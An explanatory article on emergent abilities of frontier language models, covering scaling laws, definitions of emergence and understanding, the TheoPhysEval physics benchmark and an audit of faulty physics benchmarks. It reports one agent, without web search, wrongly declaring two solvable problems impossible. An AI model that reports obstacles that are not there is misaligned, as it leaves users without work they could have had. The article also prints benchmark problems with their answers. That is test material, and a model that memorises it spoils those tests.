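# Emergent abilities in frontier language models: complex reasoning and the understanding of specialist scientific and technical literature

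## What an emergent ability is, and what it means to understand a specialist paper

Frontier language models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can now solve research problems in physics whose answers nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about finding the "Page time" (roughly, the moment when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops rising) in a four-dimensional model. Adapting the calculation from an earlier paper's five-dimensional model took one of that paper's authors about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and a computer, got the right answer.

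Nobody programmed GPT-6 Astra to calculate Page times. Researchers often call such abilities *emergent*, and they often say that a model *understands* a specialist paper when it handles the paper well. Each word covers several claims, some much easier to test than others.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Many tasks can be framed as continuing a text. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives translation as an example. If a sentence introduces the Swahili for some phrase and then breaks off, the natural next words are the translation.

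The probabilities are computed by a neural network, a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. During training, a procedure compares the network's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token a little more likely. It repeats this for each token in an enormous body of text. Programmers choose the network's structure and the training procedure. As CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains, they do not type in the fact that apples grow on trees or the rule that "bring" needs an object, though trained models learn both.

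The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 2.3 for one tenth. Researchers average this over text the model has not seen before.

Loss turns out to be very predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

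L(N) = (Nc/N)^α

N is the number of parameters (not counting those that encode vocabulary and word position), α is about 0.076 and Nc is about 8.8 × 10^13. The formula applies when the training text is plentiful and the training run is long. It gives a loss of about 3.37 for 10 million parameters, 2.83 for 100 million and 2.38 for one billion. The typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 3% to 6% to 9%. The curve is a power law because each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by the same 16%, and each doubling by about 5%. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the amount of training text and of computation, and "scale" can mean any of the three. The exact constants depend on how one splits text into tokens, and later work has replaced the original fits, but the curves are still smooth.

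### The 2022 definition

A smooth curve for average loss does not show when a model will be able to do a particular task, because a task such as three-digit addition makes up only a tiny share of the text over which the loss is averaged.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a graph of performance against scale, the line stays near the level of random guessing up to some threshold, then rises well above chance.

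Their examples are dated, but they show what the definition was for. In one test, models added and subtracted three-digit numbers and multiplied two-digit ones, with a couple of solved examples before each question. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. The first to do clearly better had 13 billion parameters and took about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train. Google's LaMDA scored clearly above zero only at 68 billion parameters. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes figures for three-digit addition alone: 1% correct at six billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Extrapolating Kaplan's formula to the last two sizes gives a fall in loss of about 18% between them, while accuracy rose tenfold.

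Another case shows how people can misread a model's failure. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell which meaning a word has in a sentence. Its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective, but Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues do not treat such thresholds as fixed, since better training text might bring an ability out in a smaller model. Researchers also dispute how much of such a jump is real and how much comes from tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

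### Three things people mean by "emergent"

In the broadest sense, an ability is emergent if nobody designed it in. By this definition, as CSET points out, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because engineers design only the network's structure and its training algorithm. That is true, but it doesn't distinguish GPT-6 Astra's ability to do physics from its ability to spell. The definition also needs a qualification for recent models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a newer class of models that go through further training aimed at reasoning. The developers of such a model set out to make it better at long calculations, even though they didn't write in the steps of the Page-time calculation.

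Wei and colleagues used "emergent" to mean *sudden with scale*, and according to Berti and colleagues, this is the most common meaning in academic papers. Showing that an ability is emergent in this sense requires a series of models that are as alike as possible except in scale, with the ability missing from the smaller models and present in the larger ones. The Page-time result doesn't meet this requirement, because Chandra and colleagues compared five agents built on models from different developers, which differ in far more than size. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or gradually.

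"Emergent" can also mean *surprising to observers*, but this definition depends on what the observers expect. CSET describes a forecasting competition run by Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley. In 2021, the forecasters badly underestimated how well models would do on certain tests a year later. Their 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much closer. By this definition, an ability could stop being emergent just because forecasters improved.

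Krakauer and colleagues think that most discussions of emergence in language models misuse the term. In physics, a fluid emerges from its molecules in the sense that a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, predict its behaviour without anyone tracking each molecule. This kind of emergence doesn't have to be sudden or surprising. They would reserve the term for cases where a network both performs a task successfully and has formed compact internal representations that account for the success. A test score alone can't establish this, because it requires looking inside the network.

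### Understanding, taken apart

"Does the model understand the paper?" is too vague to test, but it can be split into more specific abilities: recalling the paper's content, explaining its terms, adapting its method to a new case, finding its errors, and weighing it against other papers. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks, in both people and machines.

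Recall is the simplest of these operations. In the Page-time case, it means reproducing the five-dimensional equations without looking them up. Chandra and colleagues ran their whole test again with web search switched off, and GPT-6 Astra's score fell only from 98% to 92%, although many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature. This is good evidence that the model had stored a lot of physics. But a model could store a formula without being able to tell where it applies. Failing to recall a formula also proves little about the other operations, since a model can find it with a search engine.

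Explaining terms is a better test for human students, because someone who can state the rules of a haiku can nearly always recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of why this inference works for people. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F_h the set of interpretations that humans might hold. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any member of F_h that gives the correct answer to all of them must be f*. A person who believes that haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will make consistent mistakes, which a short exam will expose. But if a model's interpretation can fall outside F_h, the model can pass the exam and still have the concept wrong.

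They then tested for this in seven models, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit an example of a concept they had just defined correctly. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. These models are now old, and their failure rates shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. Whatever the rates, a good definition is weak evidence of understanding until someone has checked that, in the model being tested, defining concepts correctly goes with using them correctly.

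Adapting a method is harder to fake. The Page-time problem changes the number of dimensions, which alters some of the equations. The new equations have no exact solution, so the model has to solve them numerically and take care near points where they diverge. Two weaker agents in the same test, built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is recall without adaptation. Philosophers of science have a more general version of this test. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) treats correct answers to "what if things had been different?" questions as a key sign of scientific understanding. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied the idea to the language models of its day and warned that memorisation can easily pass for reasoning when the task is familiar. Success on a changed problem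 doesn't show that a model would have picked a change worth making, since someone else chose the change, in this case to four dimensions.

To find errors, a reader has to check the text against its own reasoning rather than defer to it. One result from the Page-time study is suggestive. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when the experts rechecked their own solutions they found subtle mistakes, and in each of these cases the model's answer matched the corrected one. However, the model had only solved the problems, and it was people who noticed the disagreement and found its cause. A proper test would give the model a flawed paper and ask what is wrong with it. The test would also need sound papers, because a model that objects to everything would catch every error without being able to tell flawed papers from sound ones.

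Weighing a paper against others is the hardest of these operations to test, because there may be no agreed answer. A model could report the majority view only because the majority wrote more of the training text. To show that it had weighed the evidence, it would have to explain which experiment bears on which claim and why a minority might be right. A model that does the other operations well may not do this one well. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested agents on whole research projects, and a manual review of their work found that the main weaknesses were loose reasoning and limited expert intuition rather than gaps in knowledge of physics.

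A model trained to predict text will tend to write what a person who understood would have written, whether or not it has anything like understanding. This is a strong objection to treating a fluent explanation or summary as evidence of understanding. It is much weaker against a correct number that nobody had published and nobody could guess, because a derivation that merely *sounds* right will usually end in the wrong number. Krakauer and colleagues reply that a calculator also gets numbers right. They distinguish capability from intelligence, which for them means doing "more with less" by applying a few ideas to many problems, and they hold that language models have at best shown capability. Barman and colleagues' approach allows no gap between the two once the range of tasks is wide enough. More correct answers would not settle the disagreement, since it is about what "understanding" should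 require. But anyone deciding whether to trust a model with a particular paper can learn much of what they need from the narrower questions.

### Agents, effort and repeated attempts

The system that scored 98% was an agent, which is a model combined with a harness. The harness is the software that lets the model run code, search the web and work through many steps. It matters for a problem like the Page time, where getting the answer requires writing and running a numerical program.

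Scores also depend on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much hidden reasoning a model may generate before it answers. OpenAI lists levels from "none" to "max" in its documentation, though not every model supports all of them, and reports that the hidden reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Scores for the same model at different settings are therefore not directly comparable.

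Finally, a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, because it picks its tokens partly at random. Researchers therefore repeat each question k times and report one or both of two figures. Mean@k is the average accuracy over all the attempts. Pass@k is the share of questions that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of five questions:

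| Question | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | 4 |
| B | right | wrong | right | right | 3 |
| C | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 1 |
| D | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 1 |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 |

Nine of the twenty attempts are right, so mean@4 is 45%. Four of the five questions have at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 80%.

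We can estimate pass@2 from the same table. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains the standard formula, 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), for a question with c right answers among n attempts. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives the chance that k attempts, drawn from the n without repeats, include a right one. With k = 2, questions A and B get 1, C and D get 1/2 each, and E gets 0, for an average of 60%.

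Mean@k is the relevant figure for someone who will ask once and rely on the answer. Pass@k suits someone who can recognise a right answer, for example by running a check, but a physicist with an unpublished problem often can't. The two can differ noticeably even for strong models. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean@4 of 87% and a pass@4 of 98% for GPT-5.6-Sol on a corrected set of condensed matter problems. Chandra and colleagues ran their full set only once per agent under each condition, so their percentages correspond to k = 1, and a second run could give somewhat different results.

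## Solving unpublished physics problems

In early 2025, language models could solve most undergraduate physics problems but few research-level ones. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 57 problems at five levels of difficulty and averaged their scores over five attempts at each problem (mean@5). OpenAI's o3-mini scored 97% and 100% on the two undergraduate levels, 57% on the harder graduate problems and 15% on the 11 research-level ones. OpenAI's o1 did best on the research level, with 18%, and GPT-4o solved none of those problems. Even counting a problem as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded (pass@5), the two best models solved only three of the 11 (27%). Each research-level problem was a single step from a paper, and a good graduate student could have worked out most of them.

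TheoPhysEval appeared twenty months later, in October 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of its 50 problems. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the problems differ and the earlier models worked largely without tools. But the newer problems are, if anything, harder. A typical one takes a world expert up to about a day, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer.

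### How the experts made the problems

Problems for a test like this are hard to find. The problem's author must know the answer, and the answer must be unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess. Physicists normally publish their good results, so Chandra and colleagues advised contributors to publish any important result and submit a smaller one.

Some contributors took a result from their research notes that they had never written up. More often they took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. The contributor could then get the answer by modifying existing code. Anyone else would have to find the paper, understand it, rebuild the calculation and adapt it. Supervisors often set this kind of exercise for new research students.

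The problems cover 11 areas, with the most in quantum field theory (seven) and in gravitation and cosmology (six). A few are easy to state. In one, two players hide in two of three holes, each knowing only their own position, and take turns ordering an air strike on a hole. The task is to find each player's best strategy, which all five agents did. At the other extreme, a chain of four problems, each using the output of the one before, asks the agent to write from scratch a program that calculates how electrons behave in a crystal of magnesium and boron. Nobody has published that crystal's structure, so there is no value to look up.

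Contributors sent the hardest problems they could think of, but Chandra and colleagues did not exclude problems just because an agent could already solve them. A test that excludes such problems will produce low scores whatever the models can do. They wanted this test to resemble the calculations that physicists face.

### Why the answers became numbers

The answer to a theoretical calculation is often a formula, and people can write the same formula in many ways with different symbols. A model judge could compare the agent's formula with the expert's, but TPBench shows that a model's grades can be unreliable. Chung and colleagues had GPT-4o grade whole solutions from A to D. It gave an A to 36 of o3-mini's 55 attempts at research-level problems, while an automatic check of the final answers accepted only about eight.

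Chandra and colleagues avoided the difficulty by asking for numerical answers. One physicist had contributed a question about the rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) turn into light inside a solid, whose answer would have been a formula. The organisers specified the material, the axions' speed and the strength of their interaction with light, and asked for the rate at two axion masses. Across the set, they also supplied some values that the calculations don't need, so an agent couldn't tell from the prompt alone which quantities the answer depends on.

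A faulty argument will rarely produce a number that is correct to several digits. But two prompts left a convention unspecified, so a sound calculation could give more than one number. The organisers discovered this after the final runs and accepted answers that followed from any of the conventions the agents had chosen.

### Five agents, two tracks

Each agent got a prompt and worked alone, with no hints. It could search the web on the "realistic" track but not on the "isolated" track. On both tracks, it could write and run programs on a modest virtual machine with two processors and 4 GB of memory. It had eight hours per problem, or 20 for the linked ones, and no limit on tokens or money. The organisers set each model's reasoning effort to the highest available level.

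| Agent and harness | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude Code) | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Antigravity) | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (Codex) | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 (Claude Code) | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | $312 |

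The costs are at list prices, though the organisers paid $180 for GLM across both tracks through a subscription. Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. DeepSeek's agent used about 27 times as many tokens as Astra's but solved 22 fewer problems.

These scores are far above those on CritPt, another test of research-level physics. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) gives a published CritPt score of 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol and no higher for GPT-6 Astra. However, Ansari and colleagues audited supposed errors in such tests and traced most of them to faulty questions, reference answers or grading.

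### The Page time problem, step by step

The Page-time problem concerns a black string, which is a black hole stretched out into a line, in a curved four-dimensional spacetime. Two surfaces called branes form walls of this spacetime and meet at an edge called the defect. Physicists calculate the entropy of the radiation by comparing the areas of two other kinds of surface. One runs from the defect to a brane, and its area stays fixed. The other runs from the defect through the black string's horizon to a second defect on the far side, and its area grows with time. The smaller area gives the entropy. At first the growing area is smaller, so the entropy rises until the two areas are equal, which happens at the Page time. After that, the fixed area is smaller, so the entropy stays level.

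To solve the problem, an agent first has to find a 2021 paper by Geng, Karch, Raju and others, which does a similar calculation in five dimensions and explains what the terse question means.

The next step is to find the equations for four dimensions. The surfaces always have two dimensions fewer than the spacetime they sit in, so their "area" is a three-dimensional volume in five dimensions and an ordinary area in four. This changes the quantity to minimise, and therefore the equations for the shape of the surfaces. Chandra and colleagues call this step straightforward, though it takes some care.

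The last step is numerical. Some terms of the new equations become infinite at the ends of the range, so a program can't start exactly there. The usual remedy is to derive an approximate series solution near each end by hand and start the program a little way in. The program then uses the shooting method. It guesses a starting value, follows the solution to the other end, measures how far it misses the condition there, and adjusts the guess. Once it has computed both surfaces, it can find the time at which their areas match.

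Astra and Opus got the correct number on both tracks. Astra's attempt with web search cost $1.78, while Raju spent a day on the problem. The organisers estimate that before modern agents, only a few other experts could have solved the problem, and that it would have taken them several days.

The other three agents failed on both tracks. With web search, Gemini and GLM applied the formulas for five dimensions. Without web search, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek minimised the length of a curve instead of the area of a surface, which would have been right in three dimensions. So these agents knew, or found, a method for this type of problem but applied it in the wrong number of dimensions, a mistake an expert would probably notice at once.

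### What web search changed

Without web search, Astra failed three problems it had solved with search, wrongly declaring two of them impossible to solve. Opus scored 46 both times, but without search it lost two problems and gained two others. One of the gains was a calculation about particles drifting in the flow around two vortices. Without search, Opus used the starting conditions given in the prompt, whereas with search it had taken them from a related paper. Finding the right source can evidently do harm when the agent copies from it too closely, as Gemini and GLM also did with the Page time.

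The other gain had little to do with physics. On the realistic track, Opus repeatedly hit its output length limit on a field theory problem and never produced a valid answer.

GLM's score looks strangest because it solved five more problems without web search than with it. Four of the five come from the linked crystal problems. On the realistic track, which allows web search, GLM made a sign error early in that chain, and the error carried through to all four answers. Without the chain, GLM solved 21 of the remaining 46 problems with web search and 22 without, a negligible difference.

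One problem shows how much an agent without web access must already know. The task is to find the lowest frequencies of a field in a spacetime described in a 2016 paper. The organisers say no human could begin without the text of that paper, because the question uses its notation. Astra and Opus both solved it without web access. The organisers supplied key references on both tracks for a few problems, but in most cases the isolated agents worked from memory alone.

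### The problem that no agent solved

One problem shows a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. The equation must be an autonomous differential equation (one in which time doesn't appear explicitly), with at most five terms, round coefficients between −1000 and 1000, and no derivative of order greater than one. The intended answer was:

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550

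The term f(t − 1) makes the curve's slope depend on its height one unit of time earlier. D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives, whose orders lie between zero (leaving the function unchanged) and one (differentiating it once). Their values depend on the function's whole history since time zero. Few people who read "differential equation" would think of delayed terms or fractional derivatives.

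Chandra and colleagues concede that the question plays on the term and may look unfair. They kept it because physicists sometimes have to infer a process from imperfect data, adjusting their initial assumptions as they work. The problem is also inherently harder to solve than to set, since its author picked an equation and plotted it, while the solver has to search an enormous number of candidate equations. The intended answer isn't unique, and the organisers would have accepted any equation that fitted the curve by eye.

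Astra spent 42 cents on this problem on the realistic track, the least it spent on any of the 50 problems. Opus spent $16.72 and also failed. In a separate chat session, Astra did guess that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delay, but it didn't search the possible coefficients thoroughly enough to find one that worked. This looks more like stopping early than missing knowledge, though one problem is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

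### When the experts were wrong

Astra's score was lower before the experts corrected their own mistakes. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes Raju, who coordinated the project with Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind, as putting the initial figure in the late eighties. If that means 44 out of 50, the experts had wrong answers to five of the problems they had set, or one in ten.

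The paper mentions only that a closer look and consultation with the experts brought this to light. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a larger role for the model. The team showed Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra instead pointed to errors in those solutions, and the experts found them when they rechecked their calculations.

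This is close to a demanding test of error-finding, because the mistakes were subtle enough that specialists missed them. But Astra had already solved each problem, which makes it much easier to see where another solution goes wrong. The team also had reason to ask only where the answers disagreed, so the exercise didn't include the correct solutions that a proper test needs.

Correcting the answer key after seeing the agents' answers could have inflated the score if the experts had deferred to the agents' confident answers, but they found specific mistakes in their own working. The check would have missed a wrong expert answer that matched a wrong agent answer. However, because the answers were numbers that nobody could guess, both would have had to make the same mistake.

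### What a single run of 50 problems can establish

Suppose that the 50 problems are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, then gives the range of long-run success rates that are compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share solved, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives about 90% to over 99% for Astra's 49 correct answers, about 81% to 97% for Opus's 46, and about 54% to 79% for Gemini's 34. "Near-perfect" is a fair description of Astra's score, but the data would also fit an agent that fails one such problem in ten.

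The ranges for Astra and Opus overlap considerably. Since both attempted the same problems, they can be compared more precisely on the ones that only one of them solved. With web search there are three, and Astra solved all of them. If the two agents were equally good, all three would favour the same agent one time in four, so the run doesn't establish that Astra is better. Astra and Gemini differed on 15 problems, and Astra solved all of them. If those two were equally good, one of them would solve all 15 only about once in 16,000 runs.

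Even these ranges are a little too narrow. GLM's sign error shows that a model can get linked problems right or wrong together, so the 50 problems carry somewhat less information than 50 independent ones would. The sample is also not random, because the organisers invited physicists they knew and checkable calculations are easier to find in some fields than in others.

### How far the result reaches

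Some contributors used AI tools while working out their answers, and Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that problems or solutions leaked into a model's training text that way. To avoid such leaks, Chung and colleagues had taken care never to enter their expert solutions into ChatGPT's user interface, from which OpenAI could take training text. Where the expert's answer was wrong, a model that had memorised it would have repeated the error, but Astra gave a different answer. Leaks could still have affected the other problems, but these cases show that Astra could solve problems of this kind without copying.

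A more basic limit is that all the problems can be solved with known techniques. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, whose answers are new and sometimes publishable but never a breakthrough. The agents also didn't have to choose what to calculate. The researchers' impression, from experience rather than measurement, is that agents are poor at switching to a simpler and equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and tend to propose new problems that dwell on details physicists find dull.

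Scores for models released since October don't seem to have appeared yet, and they would be harder to interpret because the problems and their solutions are now public. Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version. He thought the contributors had already sent the hardest well-defined problems they could, and that harder questions would be open research with no known answers.

### What physicists report from their own work

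Physicists describe similar abilities outside the test. Kagan-Kans reports that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, has credited Opus in recent papers, and that Juan Maldacena acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers this year. Maldacena uses them for some calculations and to search the literature. Another physicist wrote on X that Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of a PhD thesis in ten hours, when the original had taken a year and 500 pages of calculation by hand. This is weaker evidence of ability than solving an unpublished problem, because theses are usually public and the result may have been in the model's training data.

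Older models already saved time on this scale but needed close supervision. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a real calculation and had a finished paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. Schwartz also wrote in *vibe physics*, his account published by the model's developer, Anthropic, that the model was sloppy enough to need an expert to check its work.

Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, a co-author of the paper behind the Page-time problem, had written one of the wrong answers in TheoPhysEval. He told Kagan-Kans that he has since been sending Astra one of his old papers every day to look for missed errors, and that it comments on nearly all of them. OpenAI gives him an expensive subscription for free. The value of these checks depends on how many of the comments prove correct when Karch redoes the calculations.

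## Why physics tests scored models too low, and how to check a test

GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the problems in TheoPhysEval, but its published score on CritPt is no higher than 32%. That is odd, because CritPt sounds easier. A TheoPhysEval problem can take an expert a day, whereas *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares CritPt's challenges to the warm-up exercises a supervisor might give a junior graduate student.

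In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a team based mainly at Yale, reported that faulty questions, answer keys and grading accounted for most of the failures they examined in six physics tests, which they had physicists check. Two of the team's leaders, John Sous and Arman Cohan, had earlier helped to build such a test, *Physics*. Feng, Zhao and colleagues reported that the best model they tried on it, o3-mini, solved only 59.9% of 1,297 university-level problems, and they took this as a sign of substantial limitations. The same model got almost full marks on TPBench's undergraduate problems. Harder problems could explain such a gap, but so could faulty ones, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

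### Six tests and the people who checked them

Three of the six tests draw mainly on existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to Physics Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics contains more advanced problems.

Experts wrote new questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, for which nearly 1,000 contributors wrote 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) describe the full exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduced 50 questions on the theory of condensed matter, such as magnets and superconductors. CritPt has 71 challenges from more than 50 physicists, with one used as a public example and the other 70 for testing. When CritPt appeared in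 September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, averaged 5.7% on its own and 12.6% with web search and the ability to run code.

Faculty members and other researchers audited CritPt and CMT-Benchmark. Each problem had one reviewer, who worked within their own subfield and outlined their own approach before reading any reference solution. Physics PhD students checked the other four tests. They saw the question, the reference solution, the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI. Most cases went to two students, who reviewed them separately, and a third settled any disagreement.

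### Three reasons for a wrong mark

The auditors gave each case one of three labels. A *model error* means the question and reference answer are sound but the model answered incorrectly. A *grader error* means the model's answer is right but the grading program or model judge rejected it. A *benchmark error* means the question or reference answer is faulty. The benchmark error label took precedence over the other two, so these cases never counted against the model.

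One grader error comes from PHYBench. Three identical balls touch one another on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top, and each ball has weight P. The task is to find the tension in the rope.

The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from the top ball to each lower one makes an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3). Three contact forces N along these lines support the top ball's weight P, so 3N√(2/3) = P and N = P/√6. The horizontal part of each force, N/√3, pushes a lower ball outward. The rope pulls that ball back in two directions 60° apart, with a combined force of √3 T. These forces balance, so T = N/3 = P/(3√6).

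GPT-5.6-Sol gave exactly this answer, P/(3√6). The reference answer was √6 P/18, which is the same value, about 0.136 P, with the top and bottom of the fraction multiplied by √6. But PHYBench grades by "expression edit distance", which measures how different two formulas look, and its program gave the model zero.

One faulty challenge in CritPt concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which tiny magnets called spins sit on a honeycomb lattice and interact with their neighbours. The challenge sets the strength of each interaction to 1 and asks for the number of lowest-energy states, how many of them belong to a certain class, and their energy to three decimal places. It does not give the Hamiltonian, the formula that defines the energy.

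Some physicists write that formula with Pauli matrices, and others use spin operators, which are half as large. Each interaction multiplies two of them, so using spin operators makes every energy a quarter as large. The two counts stay the same, but the energy has two defensible values, and a model that chose the "wrong" one would fail the whole challenge. The auditor repaired the question by writing out the Hamiltonian with Pauli matrices. CritPt already required contributors to state all symbols, conventions and units, but that rule didn't prevent the mistake.

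Some faults are much cruder. One PRISM-Physics problem is to find how long an electron takes to reach a detector, but it gives no speed, distance or other data. An HLE-Physics problem is to find the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, neither of which can be negative, yet the reference answer was −√2. The contributor had derived the right expression but made an arithmetic error in the last step, where the correct value is 2 − √2.

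### What the auditors checked and what they found

On four of the tests, the auditors reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. For HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and the auditors saw the question only if the grader rejected all five. For PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, the model had one attempt. The auditors reviewed 250 of the 502 questions and excluded those they judged faulty.

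For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they reviewed questions the model had solved as well as those it had missed. They covered all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark but only 56 of the 70 in CritPt, because they lacked experts for the rest. Where they could, they repaired faulty questions and answers instead of dropping them, fixing 29 of 30 in CMT-Benchmark and 19 of 21 in CritPt.

The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's scores and the auditors' labels.

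| Test | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
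| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |

The scores are averages over four attempts (mean@4), except for the first CritPt score, which is an average over five (mean@5) from Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes model comparisons. Other models' CritPt scores also rose, from 28.6% to 78.2% for Claude Fable 5 and from 23.4% to 66.7% for Kimi K3, an open model.

Ansari and colleagues give two totals for genuine model errors. In the four tests where they audited failures, 12 of the 250 failures were the model's fault, or 4.8%. Across all six tests, the figure is 19 of 308, or 6.2%. The second total is harder to interpret because, for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, it counts every faulty question the reviewers found, including any the model had answered acceptably. For those two tests it also leaves out grader errors, because outsiders did not have the original verdicts on individual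 questions. The first total is the better measure of how often a failure was the model's fault.

Neither figure is the model's error rate. GPT-5.6-Sol still failed about 21% of its attempts on the corrected HLE-Physics questions, although the audit had found only eight model errors there. Much of this difference arises because the auditors saw only questions that the model had failed five times in a row. If the model gets a question right one time in three, it has only about a 13% chance of failing all five attempts, so most such questions never reached the auditors.

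### How far to trust the new scores

The scores before and after an audit often cover different questions, and on HLE-Physics this accounts for the whole rise. The model averaged about 96 right answers per attempt before the audit (47.3% of 202 questions) and about 91 after it (78.7% of 116). Its score rose because the auditors removed 86 questions that it had failed. On PHYBench, the average number of right answers rose from about 27 to about 79 even though the set had shrunk, and most of that rise came from better grading.

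Removing bad questions from a test is reasonable, but looking for them only among a model's failures can inflate its score. Suppose a test has 100 sound questions and a model solves 70 of them. If auditors check only the 30 failures and wrongly discard ten as ambiguous, the score rises to 70 out of 90, or 78%. If they had also wrongly discarded a third of the passes, the score would have stayed at about 70%.

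The reviewers' disagreements suggest how large this effect could be. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and gave different labels in 56. In 34 of those, they disagreed only about whether the question or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, one of them blamed the model. Even if all 22 were counted as model errors, there would be at most 34 genuine errors among the 250 cases, or 14%. For HLE-Physics alone, the reviewers disagreed in 13 cases about whether the question or the answer was faulty. Restoring all 13 questions and counting them as failures would lower the corrected score from 79% to about 71%, still far above 47%. These estimates don't account for mistakes that both reviewers made, perhaps because both had read the same AI-written review.

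Nobody audited the 252 accepted answers. Some were probably wrong answers that matched a wrong key, or lucky guesses at a badly posed question. When the reviewers checked every CMT-Benchmark question, they found faults in 60%, so it would be surprising if the questions that models passed on the other tests had none. These hidden faults could raise or lower the corrected scores, since a model may match a wrong key on one attempt and lose marks for a correct answer on the next.

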